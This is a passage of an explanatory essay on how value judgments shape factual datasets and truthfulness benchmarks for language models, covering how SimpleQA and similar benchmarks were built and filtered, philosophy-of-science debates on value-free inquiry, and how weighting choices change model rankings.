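# Value judgments in factual datasets for training and testing AI

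## Factual datasets and the idea of value-free science

A factual dataset is a collection of statements, or of questions with answers, that its makers treat as true or false. Developers use these datasets to train or test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A typical entry asks who received a particular engineering award in 2010 and supplies a name. Although the entry does not look like an opinion, somebody decided that the award was worth asking about, worded the question, picked the web pages that would settle it, and decided how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about which choices like these bring moral, political or practical values into an inquiry, and which of those values harm it. They developed their terms for scientists testing theories, but the terms apply well enough to datasets once one knows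 how datasets are made.

### Training and testing

Language models often write fluent but false sentences. Developers call these hallucinations and use factual datasets to reduce and count them.

During training, a developer puts a question to the model and compares the response with the reference answer, which the dataset treats as correct. A program turns the comparison into a number, the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. *KARL* (2026) uses three levels of reward, one each for a correct response, a wrong response, and abstention, which is declining to answer. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r(y, a*), where r is the reward, y the response and a* the reference answer. Because the reward depends on a* and not directly on the facts, training pulls the model towards a* even if a* is mistaken or is only one of two defensible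 answers.

Developers also reuse older datasets. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses new training sets made partly from TriviaQA, a question collection from 2017. Rules written for one purpose can then shape a model that someone else trains for another.

Developers can test a model's truthfulness without changing the model. They use a truthfulness benchmark, which combines a factual dataset with a scoring rule to measure how often a model says what is true. One example is FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions within *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Its designers wanted facts that users care about and that Wikipedia confirms. Another is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. Haas, Yona and colleagues write in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) that it "quickly became an industry standard",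 though their audit found wrong answers and an uneven mix of topics. OpenAI published the rules for constructing SimpleQA in some detail, so it is a good case to follow from start to finish.

### How OpenAI made SimpleQA

Before anyone wrote a question, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) chose to restrict the dataset in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* to short questions with one answer each, because a long answer from a chatbot can contain dozens of claims that are each laborious to check. This made factuality easier to measure but narrowed what the dataset covered. They acknowledged leaving open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes long answers truthfully.

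OpenAI then hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions. Each question had to have a "single, indisputable answer". A trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. The trainer had to ask which city or which company they met in. Removing this kind of ambiguity is mostly a matter of careful wording, but the rule also excludes questions on which good sources differ, however much those questions matter to people. Excluding them is a decision about which facts belong in a test of truthfulness.

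Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Trainers could not satisfy this rule by adding "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the dataset contrived, which is largely a judgment of taste. Every question had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that the same test could be used for models with different training dates.

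The questions also had to be difficult for existing models. While writing, the trainer saw responses to the question from four OpenAI models and marked each one as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to start again with a new question. For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI swapped one for the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier, so that small models would get some right. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), gives a looser version of the rule, in which "most questions" had to induce hallucinations from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Under the stricter version, a fact that all four models got right could not enter the dataset. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also filtered for difficulty, but it used a group of open-source models, and filtering against different models lets different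 facts through.

ChatGPT did some of the editing. It checked the drafts for missing units, answers that could change, and questions with more than one possible answer, sent faulty drafts back to the trainers, and tidied the grammar of the rest.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and said whether the question had one indisputable, lasting answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or the second trainer objected. It also required that the two to four web pages the trainers had found between them come from at least two website domains. OpenAI chose to require two trainers and two domains, though it could have required three of either. It also chose to count domains, which is easier than finding out whether one site copied the other.

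As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were mistakes by the grading program and 13 were the third trainer's own. The other 28 came from real faults in the dataset, and Wei and colleagues therefore estimate an error rate of about 3%. Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance. In others, reputable sources disagreed, despite a rule meant to exclude such disputes. For example, history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. The estimate also misses any error that all three trainers took from the same bad page, because their answers would match.

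### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

The choices in this procedure rest on both epistemic and non-epistemic values. Epistemic values are standards that help in finding the truth, such as accuracy and consistency with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* also lists scope, simplicity, explanatory power and coherence with accepted theories. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, cultural or practical standards, such as justice and convenience.

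Using a second trainer is an almost purely epistemic choice, since it serves accuracy. Keeping questions short so that grading is fast and cheap is a practical choice, which Wei and colleagues list among their goals as "good researcher UX" (user experience). The difficulty rule is harder to classify. Its rationale seems epistemic, because a test that every model passes is uninformative, but the rule also serves developers who want to see their next model improve on the last.

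Philosophers also have trouble distinguishing epistemic from non-epistemic values. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, Elliott discusses Daniel Steel's definition, on which a value is epistemic if it promotes the acquisition of true beliefs. Elliott points out that a scientist may be unable to tell which values do this in a given case until she knows which beliefs are true. The distinction is still usable in clear cases, which include most choices in a dataset.

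Epistemic values can also conflict with one another. A complicated curve may fit a set of measurements more accurately than a simple one, so the researcher has to decide how much simplicity to give up for accuracy. SimpleQA similarly gives up scope for reliability by excluding disputable questions. Most philosophers think such trade-offs do not harm objectivity, and worry instead about non-epistemic values.

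### The value-free ideal and what it permits

The value-free ideal is that "Scientists should strive to minimize the influence of contextual values on scientific reasoning" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), where "contextual" means non-epistemic. An inquiry can be divided into four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer on that evidence, and spreading or applying the result. The ideal applies only to gathering evidence and accepting an answer. Ward mentions in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* that we rightly spend more on human diseases than on koala diseases. A defender of the ideal can agree, because this is a choice about which problems to study.

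The value-free ideal states what scientists should aim at. The claim that they can judge evidence without non-epistemic values is a separate one, which the encyclopedia calls the value-neutrality thesis. Some philosophers defend the aim while doubting that anyone fully reaches it. Of the ideal's several versions, the standard one comes from Heather Douglas, who described it, in order to attack it, as the view that judgments in evaluating and accepting results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". Elliott reports that most philosophers of science now reject this version, largely because of arguments about the consequences of errors, but he thinks some other versions could survive.

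Under the value-free ideal, OpenAI may include questions about television, politics or municipal history in a dataset for any reason it likes, but it may not mark an answer as correct because somebody would prefer it to be. The rules about which web pages count, and how many, are a less clear case. On the encyclopedia's wording, the ideal covers them because they are part of gathering evidence. Douglas's wording concerns evaluation and acceptance, so whether it covers them depends on whether picking a source already amounts to accepting what it says, as it often does with a dataset.

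The idea that researchers may choose topics by their values goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he defined a value-judgment as a practical evaluation of something as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. He distinguished this from value-relevance, a term he took from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert. Social scientists, he wrote, pick their problems by "the value-relevance of the phenomena treated", but they must solve those problems "non-evaluatively". Critics had objected that selecting a subject already involves an evaluation. Weber thought this missed the point, since he had never asked social scientists to select their subjects without one.

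SimpleQA's published examples include a question about the date when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold, an award for sales. The question has value-relevance because somebody found pop music worth including. The dataset does not contain the further claim that the album deserved its success.

Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, defends Weber against what he considers decades of misreading. In his example, levels of poverty are a factual matter that interests people of many political views, but the definition of poverty depends partly on values. He argues that neutrality requires researchers to explore what follows from different definitions rather than promote one as the only valid one. An essay has room for this, but a dataset entry with a single reference answer does not, unless the question itself names the definition.

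### Four claims that "value-laden" can make

A dataset is value-laden if it depends on a non-epistemic value judgment that someone could reasonably have made differently. This definition does not specify how the dataset depends on the judgment. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, showed that values can motivate a choice, justify it, cause it, or be affected by it. Her list needs some adapting because a dataset consists of sentences as well as choices, and it helps to distinguish four claims.

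One claim is that values caused the dataset's contents, even if the people choosing those contents didn't share the values or know of them. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, concerned that biomedical research had long left out female subjects, began to encourage researchers to collect data by sex. Ward observes that the policy has since shaped the work of scientists who may never have thought about equality. Similarly, a trainer who looks for an obscure fact because OpenAI wants a hard test need not share or know of the values behind that request. The claim also covers values that consciously motivate someone. It is true of nearly any dataset made on purpose, and it doesn't make the answers less correct, since Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 regardless of why a trainer asked about it.

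Or the complaint may be that the sentences themselves express values. Some words both describe and evaluate, and philosophers call them thick terms; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "dangerous technology" as an example. SimpleQA's published sample questions use descriptive words such as "received", "certified" and "married". A question that asked for the year of a "massacre" would require the model to go along with a judgment about the event in order to answer. Anyone can find such terms by reading the dataset, without knowing its history.

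A third claim concerns the labels, meaning the true/false marks or reference answers. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset, drawn from an Audubon Society field guide, that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The dataset classes mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, which is sensible for someone about to eat one but misleads anyone who wants to learn what the experts had established. The evidence supports that label only when combined with a premise about which mistake is worse. A label that does not depend on such a premise can involve judgment without being value-laden in this sense. For example, a trainer who prefers one website's date for Nixon's retirement because she thinks the site is more accurate has made an epistemic choice, whether or not it is a good one.

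Finally, someone may mean that the use of a dataset favours some people over others. This can happen whatever its makers intended, and even if its answers are true. SimpleQA's difficulty rule raises this possibility, because trainers collected questions that OpenAI's own models got wrong. Wei and colleagues therefore looked at the models of a competitor, Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, and they concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. That conclusion is reasonable, but we cannot tell from Claude's low score how much higher GPT-4o would have scored without the difficulty rule.

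Much disagreement goes away once people say which claim they are making. If one person calls SimpleQA value-laden because of its difficulty rule, and another denies it because they are thinking of Sugeno's award, they may not actually disagree.

### Why these values are hard to see

The record of such choices is often lost. Nobody preserved which of the mushrooms had been of unknown edibility, so later users cannot undo the choice or find out what difference it made. Högberg and colleagues describe a similar case in MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. In the 1990s its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because the computers of the time had limited resources. This practical compromise became a property of the data, and the thousands of programs that researchers have since trained on the small images cannot read the originals.

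Filtering similarly hides disagreement. OpenAI dropped the questions on which its trainers disagreed, so a user who downloads the dataset sees only facts that nobody seemed to dispute. The release does not identify the trainers either, as Haas and colleagues note, so users cannot tell whose interests a run of similar questions reflects.

Engineers call reference answers "ground truth", which can make them sound free of interpretation. The term has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it can mean a direct measurement on the ground, as opposed to an interpretation of data from a distance. In machine learning, it covers whatever labels a developer uses to train or score a model, even if a label is a guess. Högberg and colleagues want researchers to say "data construction" instead of "data collection".

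Values that everyone involved shares are even harder to notice. Weber warned scholars against accepting value judgments merely because convention makes them seem self-evident, and thought it was the job of science to question them. A second trainer who works for the same company under the same instructions is a good check on carelessness, but may well consider the same things indisputable as the first trainer does.

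Weber also described how a speaker can press a preference on an audience without stating it, by "letting the facts speak for themselves". He thought this legitimate in an election speech and abhorrent in a lecture hall. The speaker only has to select which facts to present, without saying anything false or using loaded words. Similarly, every answer in a dataset about a country could be correct even if the questions covered only its wars and famines.

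## Choosing which facts to include

Weber allowed scholars to pick their subjects by what they found worth knowing, and the makers of a factual dataset have the same freedom. They cannot decline it, however. Even someone with no view about which facts matter has to put some in and leave the rest out. The argument that this choice always rests on something besides truth goes as follows:

1. True statements are endless.
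2. A dataset holds a limited number of them.
3. All the candidates are true, so truth gives no reason to include one rather than another.
4. The maker therefore needs some other ground for choosing, and that ground is a judgment of importance.

People easily underestimate how many true statements there are. According to SimpleQA, the Colombian municipality of Turbo dates from 1840. Turbo is also a specific distance from every other town on Earth, and it has had a specific temperature at noon on every day since 1840. Most of these facts have never been written down, and hardly anyone would want them.

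Drawing facts at random does not avoid judgments of importance, because someone has to make the list to draw from. If the list were infinite, its statements could not all have the same chance of being drawn. Their probabilities must add up to one, but if each statement had the same probability p, the total would be zero if p were zero and infinite if p were any larger.

The weakest point in the argument is the claim that the other ground for choosing a fact must be a judgment of importance. The ground might be convenience, as when a trainer writes a question about whichever page happens to be open, without judging that page important. Still, somebody accepted this way of choosing, and users may well read the result as a list of things a model ought to know. A fact can then gain salience, meaning that people take it to matter because it is in the dataset, though nobody decided that it should.

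### Significant truths

A judgment of importance could in principle be purely epistemic, in which case selecting facts by importance would not make a dataset value-laden. The philosopher Philip Kitcher once held a view that might have supported this, that science aims at significant truths and that significance is not much of a problem. By the time of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he had come to think that significance depends on the interests of the people doing the inquiry.

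Kitcher compares science to mapmaking. He writes, as quoted in the Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, that scientists address issues "significant for people at a particular stage in the evolution of human culture", much as maps reflect the interests of the societies that draw them. An underground railway map shows the order of the stations but not the hills, while a geological map of the same city shows the rock but not the stations. No map shows everything, and these different choices don't make either map more accurate than the other. A railway map with two stations in the wrong order is still wrong, whatever its readers' interests. Kitcher likewise thinks that our most successful ways of representing the world are approximately correct.

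A fact that led to thousands of others would not be significant on that account if nobody had any reason to care about them. This counts against the argument, which a scientist might make, that some facts, such as the structure of DNA, matter whatever anyone's interests because they shed light on many others. The argument also does little to justify including facts found in actual datasets, such as the founding date of Turbo or the certification date of a pop album, which explain almost nothing else.

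In *Science and the Common Good*, Longino (2002) identifies Kitcher's rejection of any single standard of significance as his main departure from his earlier views. Kitcher proposed that democratic deliberation should guide what scientists study and how people apply the results, but not the scientists' methods. Applied to a dataset, this would mean that public discussion guides which topics to include, while evidence determines whether each answer is correct.

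Some selections of facts are still better than others. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Science in a Democratic Society*, a later book by Kitcher, he thinks people tie objectivity to freedom from values because they wrongly believe value judgments are arbitrary. A hiker who brings the railway map has made a mistake, and other people can explain why. Similarly, people who know what a dataset is for can criticise its selection of facts.

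### How true statements can mislead

The obvious objection is that selecting facts does not make them any less true. A trainer's liking for Colombian municipalities does not change the date Turbo was founded. A defender of the value-free ideal can add that the ideal permits values in choosing what to ask about.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology* (1995) that an account can be biased as a whole even if every part of it is true. A dataset that covers only a country's wars and famines is biased in this way, because its entries could all be correct and still leave a reader with a false belief about the country.

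Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, explained how this can happen even to people who reason well. They studied the American tobacco industry, whose research committee in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. Historians have documented the campaign but cannot easily separate its effect from other reasons attitudes changed slowly, so Weatherall and colleagues simulated it.

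In the simulation, scientists compare two treatments, A and B. They know that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, the scientists who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times. All the scientists then update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

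Policy makers run no trials. They start out doubting B, and they learn from some of the scientists, who do honest work, and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees all the results and, without inventing any, passes on only those that happen to favour A.

He has something to pass on because small trials vary. If B works 55% of the time, a trial on ten patients will still produce fewer than five successes about 26% of the time. Twenty scientists testing B will therefore supply him with about five such trials per round. Under Bayes' rule, a trial with x successes in n patients multiplies the odds that B is better by

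(p / (1 − p))^(2x − n),

where p is B's success rate on the hypothesis that it is better. With p = 0.55, a trial with four successes out of ten multiplies the odds by about 0.67. A policy maker who starts out 25% confident in B and hears of five such trials, and nothing else, ends up about 4% confident.

The scientists she listens to pull her the other way. Weatherall and colleagues write her average belief after each round as

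B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t),

where B(t) is her confidence in treatment B after round t. Y_S, the scientists' effect, is greater than 1, and Y_P, the propagandist's, is less than 1. If their product is below 1, she moves away from the truth. Under many settings the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

Everything the policy maker hears about each trial is true, but she mistakenly treats the trials as an ordinary sample when somebody has filtered them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that she might do better if her rule for updating her beliefs allowed for possible filtering.

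The filter works poorly when trials are large. With a thousand patients per trial, fewer than one trial in a thousand would favour A, so the propagandist would have almost nothing to send. He also does worse when B is much better than A and when policy makers listen to more scientists. If policy makers listen to no more scientists than before, adding scientists to the field often helps him, because he has more trials to choose from. In the basic version, a policy maker can count the same trial twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist, but the results were otherwise similar.

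The distortion can happen without anyone intending it. In another version, the policy makers heard from a journalist instead of the scientists and the propagandist. To be fair, the journalist reported one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random, and their beliefs were never more accurate than under random reporting.

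A dataset entry such as Turbo's founding date differs from the result of a small trial, which can by chance point towards a false theory. A closer parallel, also described by Weatherall and colleagues, is the tobacco committee's support for Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher whose sound work established that asbestos causes lung cancer. His conclusion was true and important, and the industry valued it because evidence about other causes of lung cancer could obscure the role of cigarettes.

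The objection therefore holds for anyone who uses a dataset one entry at a time. Someone who wants to know when Turbo was founded can ignore the other 4,325 questions in SimpleQA. It also holds for a developer who reports only that a model answered 55% of these questions correctly.

It fails when someone draws a wider conclusion from the entries, such as how truthful a model is in general. Developers build truthfulness benchmarks largely to support such conclusions. Choosing the questions is then part of gathering evidence, which the value-free ideal does cover.

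### Search queries, quizzes and wages

Dataset makers usually choose a source of questions rather than judging each fact individually, and that choice largely determines which facts are included.

*Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, uses queries that people had typed into Google's search engine, such as what color John Wilkes Booth's hair was and whether you can make and receive calls in airplane mode. This source is attractive because somebody wanted to know the answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues thought that a system able to answer such questions would be useful in a way that one trained on quizzes or school tests might not be.

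But queries had to pass several filters to enter the dataset. Each had to contain at least eight words, because longer queries are harder for software to understand, and multiple users had to have typed it within a short period. Rules about wording then selected queries that looked like questions, such as those beginning with "who", "when" or "where" followed by a suitable verb. These rules mostly missed questions beginning with "how to", which are often practical.

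Google's top five results for each question also had to include a Wikipedia page. Kwiatkowski and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Wikipedia may introduce biases. Annotators marked 14% of the questions as bad because they were ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a clearly false assumption, or asked for something other than a fact, such as an opinion. These remain in the dataset without an answer. The questions with answers are therefore fairly long ones that many people asked at about the same time and that could be answered from an encyclopedia.

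Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts. They separately gathered about six documents per question in which a program might find the answer. They wanted to test reading, and quiz questions suited this aim because they are fairly complex and are worded differently from the documents. Whether the facts were worth knowing had little to do with the choice. Quiz writers already know the answers and want questions that will entertain people and that some of them will get wrong. Developers who reuse TriviaQA to train truthful models also adopt the quiz writers' preferences about which facts to include.

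Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wanted to avoid "trivia style" knowledge. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their benchmark originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains:

- business
- humanities and social sciences
- health
- law
- software engineering
- science, engineering and mathematics

Jackson and colleagues chose these fields because together they account for 44% of US wages, because people in them increasingly use language models, and because the work depends on precise facts. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote the questions from sources that the researchers considered authoritative, with a preference for recent ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel, in million Btu per short ton. Another asks which case the Privy Council, a British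 court of appeal, decided in 2020 on remoteness of damage in contract law.

Wages are a sensible guide to what a company needs from a model it pays for. But unpaid work has no wage, so a subject's usefulness in caring for one's own children or parents doesn't count toward including it. Someone building a benchmark for families would have good reason to choose differently, so the choice is value-laden in the sense defined earlier.

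The choice of domains also affects which model ranks first. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. If Jackson and colleagues had asked only about health, Grok 4 would have ranked first with the same answers.

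### The SimpleQA Verified audit

The trainers who wrote SimpleQA's questions found their facts by browsing the web, and some of them seem to have written many questions on a single narrow topic. In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google found that 119 questions, or 2.7% of the dataset, were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Another eight were about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven were about which episode of *South Park* contained a particular event.

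Haas and colleagues suspect that many of the similar questions came from the same trainers, and they blame badly designed incentives. This is plausible because OpenAI wanted questions that had a single, unchanging answer and that its own models got wrong. A trainer who found that a question about one obscure town met these conditions could write a similar one about another.

They then cut the dataset from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and called the result SimpleQA Verified. After each step, they recalculated the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it answers correctly among those it attempts.

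| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawling | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove conflicting sources, non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
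| Remove conflicting sources, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answer | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Some choices about which facts to include are almost purely epistemic. A test with 119 near-copies of one question measures the same small piece of knowledge repeatedly, so removing most of them gives better evidence of what a model knows in general. Even this required judgment. Haas and colleagues compared the questions' meanings using a program that represents each question as a list of numbers. They treated two questions as too similar if their similarity score exceeded 0.77, a cutoff they chose because it seemed to work well. Among the Colombian questions, they kept the one about Tipacoque and dropped those about Motavita and Turbo.

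They wanted the remaining questions to represent what users might ask, but the steps they describe do not use any record of what users do ask. Allowing only one question per web page stops a single trainer's interests from dominating, but it is not evidence that users care about the remaining facts.

Websites can post a file of instructions for crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each let publishers use this file to limit what the company does with their pages. Haas and colleagues had noticed that the answers to niche questions may appear on very few sites, and they dropped every question whose reference pages came from a publisher that had used these controls. This step removed 809 questions, nearly a third of those remaining at that point.

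This rule may be a decent way to treat publishers, but it has nothing to do with whether the answers are correct. It makes a fact's eligibility for the benchmark depend partly on how its publisher feels about AI companies. If some kinds of publisher restrict crawling more than others, the benchmark will underrepresent the kinds of fact they publish.

Balancing the dataset removed another 637 questions. In the original, 32.8% of answers were dates and 24.1% were names of people, and there were more questions on science and technology than Haas and colleagues thought right. They balanced the types of answer first, then the topics. One reason they give is to avoid unfairly penalizing a model with a particular weakness, such as handling dates. But someone who wanted to know how often a model misleads its users would prefer the proportions found in users' own questions. If users often ask for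 dates, a model that is bad at dates should score badly. Equal shares can distort the overall picture for the same reason the fair journalist's reports did in the simulation.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

Removing faulty questions made the test easier, as the rise in Gemini's score from 54.0 to 58.4 suggests. Haas and colleagues wanted to leave developers about as much room for improvement as before, so they finished by dropping 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly. This lowered Gemini's score to 55.6. They had also considered difficulty in earlier steps. For example, when choosing among questions that shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

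Artificial Analysis has continued to select questions in this way. The current version of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions rather than a decline in the models. Scores range from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, while the best score on the original benchmark in 2025 was 4.8.

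Choosing difficult questions helps developers compare strong models, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often a model is right in general. A model that scores 55% on SimpleQA Verified could be right far more often in ordinary use, where people also ask easy questions.

The choice of questions can also change how models rank. Claude Sonnet 4 was 2.6 points ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini on the original SimpleQA but 4.7 points behind it on SimpleQA Verified. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 also lost about four points each. GPT-4o's drop is unsurprising, because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that it got wrong. The two Claude models' scores may have dropped because an earlier Claude was part of the same filter. That can't be the whole explanation, since the filter also included an earlier Gemini and the newer Gemini models' scores hardly changed. Corrections to the reference answers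 may also account for some of the difference.

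## Counting and weighting facts

Benchmark scores usually count every question equally. This gives more weight to topics with more questions, though it looks neutral because nobody has to say that one fact matters more than another. In SimpleQA, the founding dates of Colombian municipalities had about fifteen times the weight of Indian transport office codes because trainers had written more questions about the municipalities.

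### Scores as weighted averages

Suppose a benchmark's questions fall into n groups, such as law and medicine. As Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) write in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a model's overall score is then

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where s₁ is its score on the first group and w₁ is that group's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to one. If every question counts equally, each group's weight is its share of the questions. The groups therefore have weights even if nobody chose them.

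These weights can decide which model comes first. Say model A scores 90% on law and 40% on medicine, while model B scores 70% on both. A leads only if law has more than 60% of the weight. On a test of 1,000 equally weighted law and medicine questions, A scores 72.5% overall if 650 are about law but 67.5% if 550 are, while B scores 70% either way.

If models A and B each beat the other on at least one group of facts, some weights favour A and others favour B. A wins, for example, if all the weight is on a group where it does better. Nobody would publish a benchmark that ignores every other group, but A still wins if those groups get a small enough share of the weight.

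If A is better on every group, however, it scores higher overall under any weights, because its lead is the weighted sum of the gaps between the two models and all of those gaps are positive. People who disagree about whether law matters more than medicine can still agree that A did better.

This agreement depends on how the questions are grouped. A might be better at law and medicine overall while B is better at tax law, so someone who cares mostly about tax could still prefer B. To score higher under every possible weighting of the individual questions, A would have to answer correctly every question that B does and at least one more, which is unlikely if the two models are of similar strength.

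Someone with no view about which groups matter can treat them all the same in more than one way. Longjohn and colleagues give an example with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Models A and B each answer exactly half the questions correctly on the two large tasks, but on the small one A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B leads by 2.5 percentage points if each task counts equally, and by 0.05 points if each question does.

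The larger figure may owe a lot to luck, because all of B's lead comes from the task with only 200 questions. Longjohn and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval that runs from B leading by about 6 points to A leading by about 1. This uncertainty is about how precisely the benchmark measures the average over tasks, not whether that average is the right thing to measure.

### How often weights change the ranking

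*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from 54 existing benchmarks by subject and compared 15 models on them. In 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%), the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports. Across sets of 1,000 questions with four different mixes of subjects, a typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and 5 points in Korean.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger changes on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' responses and vote for the one they prefer. The votes measure preference, not truth, but the ranking depends on the mix of topics in the same way. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, yet three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. The ranking for simple queries and quick facts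 had a correlation of 0.76 with the overall ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Comparing rankings based on single subjects is an extreme test of the effect of weighting, since few people would give one subject all the weight. Rankings change less when the weights change moderately. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests how well models run an online store, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. It tried three sets of weights, and only two of the seven models changed places. GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when the weight on reliability was doubled at the expense of business results. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models adapt their style to a prompt, the same four models took the top four places under every scoring rule tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

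*DSAEval* (2026) has a more thorough check. It scores data science agents on their reasoning, code and final results, and tries all 66 ways of dividing the weight among these in steps of a tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first under 60 of the weightings, and MiMo-V2-Pro came first under the six that favoured code most heavily. A user who mainly wants good code has a reason to choose one of those six, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has a 60 in 66 chance of being the best choice for a given user.

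### Rankings without weights

It might seem possible to avoid weights by counting wins instead of averaging scores. Each measure of performance would get one vote, and a model would beat another if most of the measures favoured it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. In formal logic, three measures ranked three models as follows:

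| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two to one, so no model is best. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

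Averaging each model's ranks gets rid of the cycles, but it can make the order of two models depend on which others are included. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When Gordienko and colleagues added a sixteenth, Llama 2, Claude fell below GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude's rank for speed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

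The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such problem is unavoidable if a rule must work for every possible set of rankings. With three or more models, no rule can always produce a consistent order, rank one model above another when every measure does, prevent a single measure from determining the result, and also rank any two models without regard to the others. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real measures do not produce every possible set of rankings. Majority voting works, for example, if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Such an arrangement was possible for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

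Even where voting works, giving each measure one vote is a choice of weights. Two measures of speed would outvote one of accuracy.

### What counts as one fact

Counting facts equally also requires knowing where one fact ends and the next begins. The problem is easy to miss in a short question with one answer, but it is obvious in longer texts. Developers score these with software that splits them into separate claims and checks each one.

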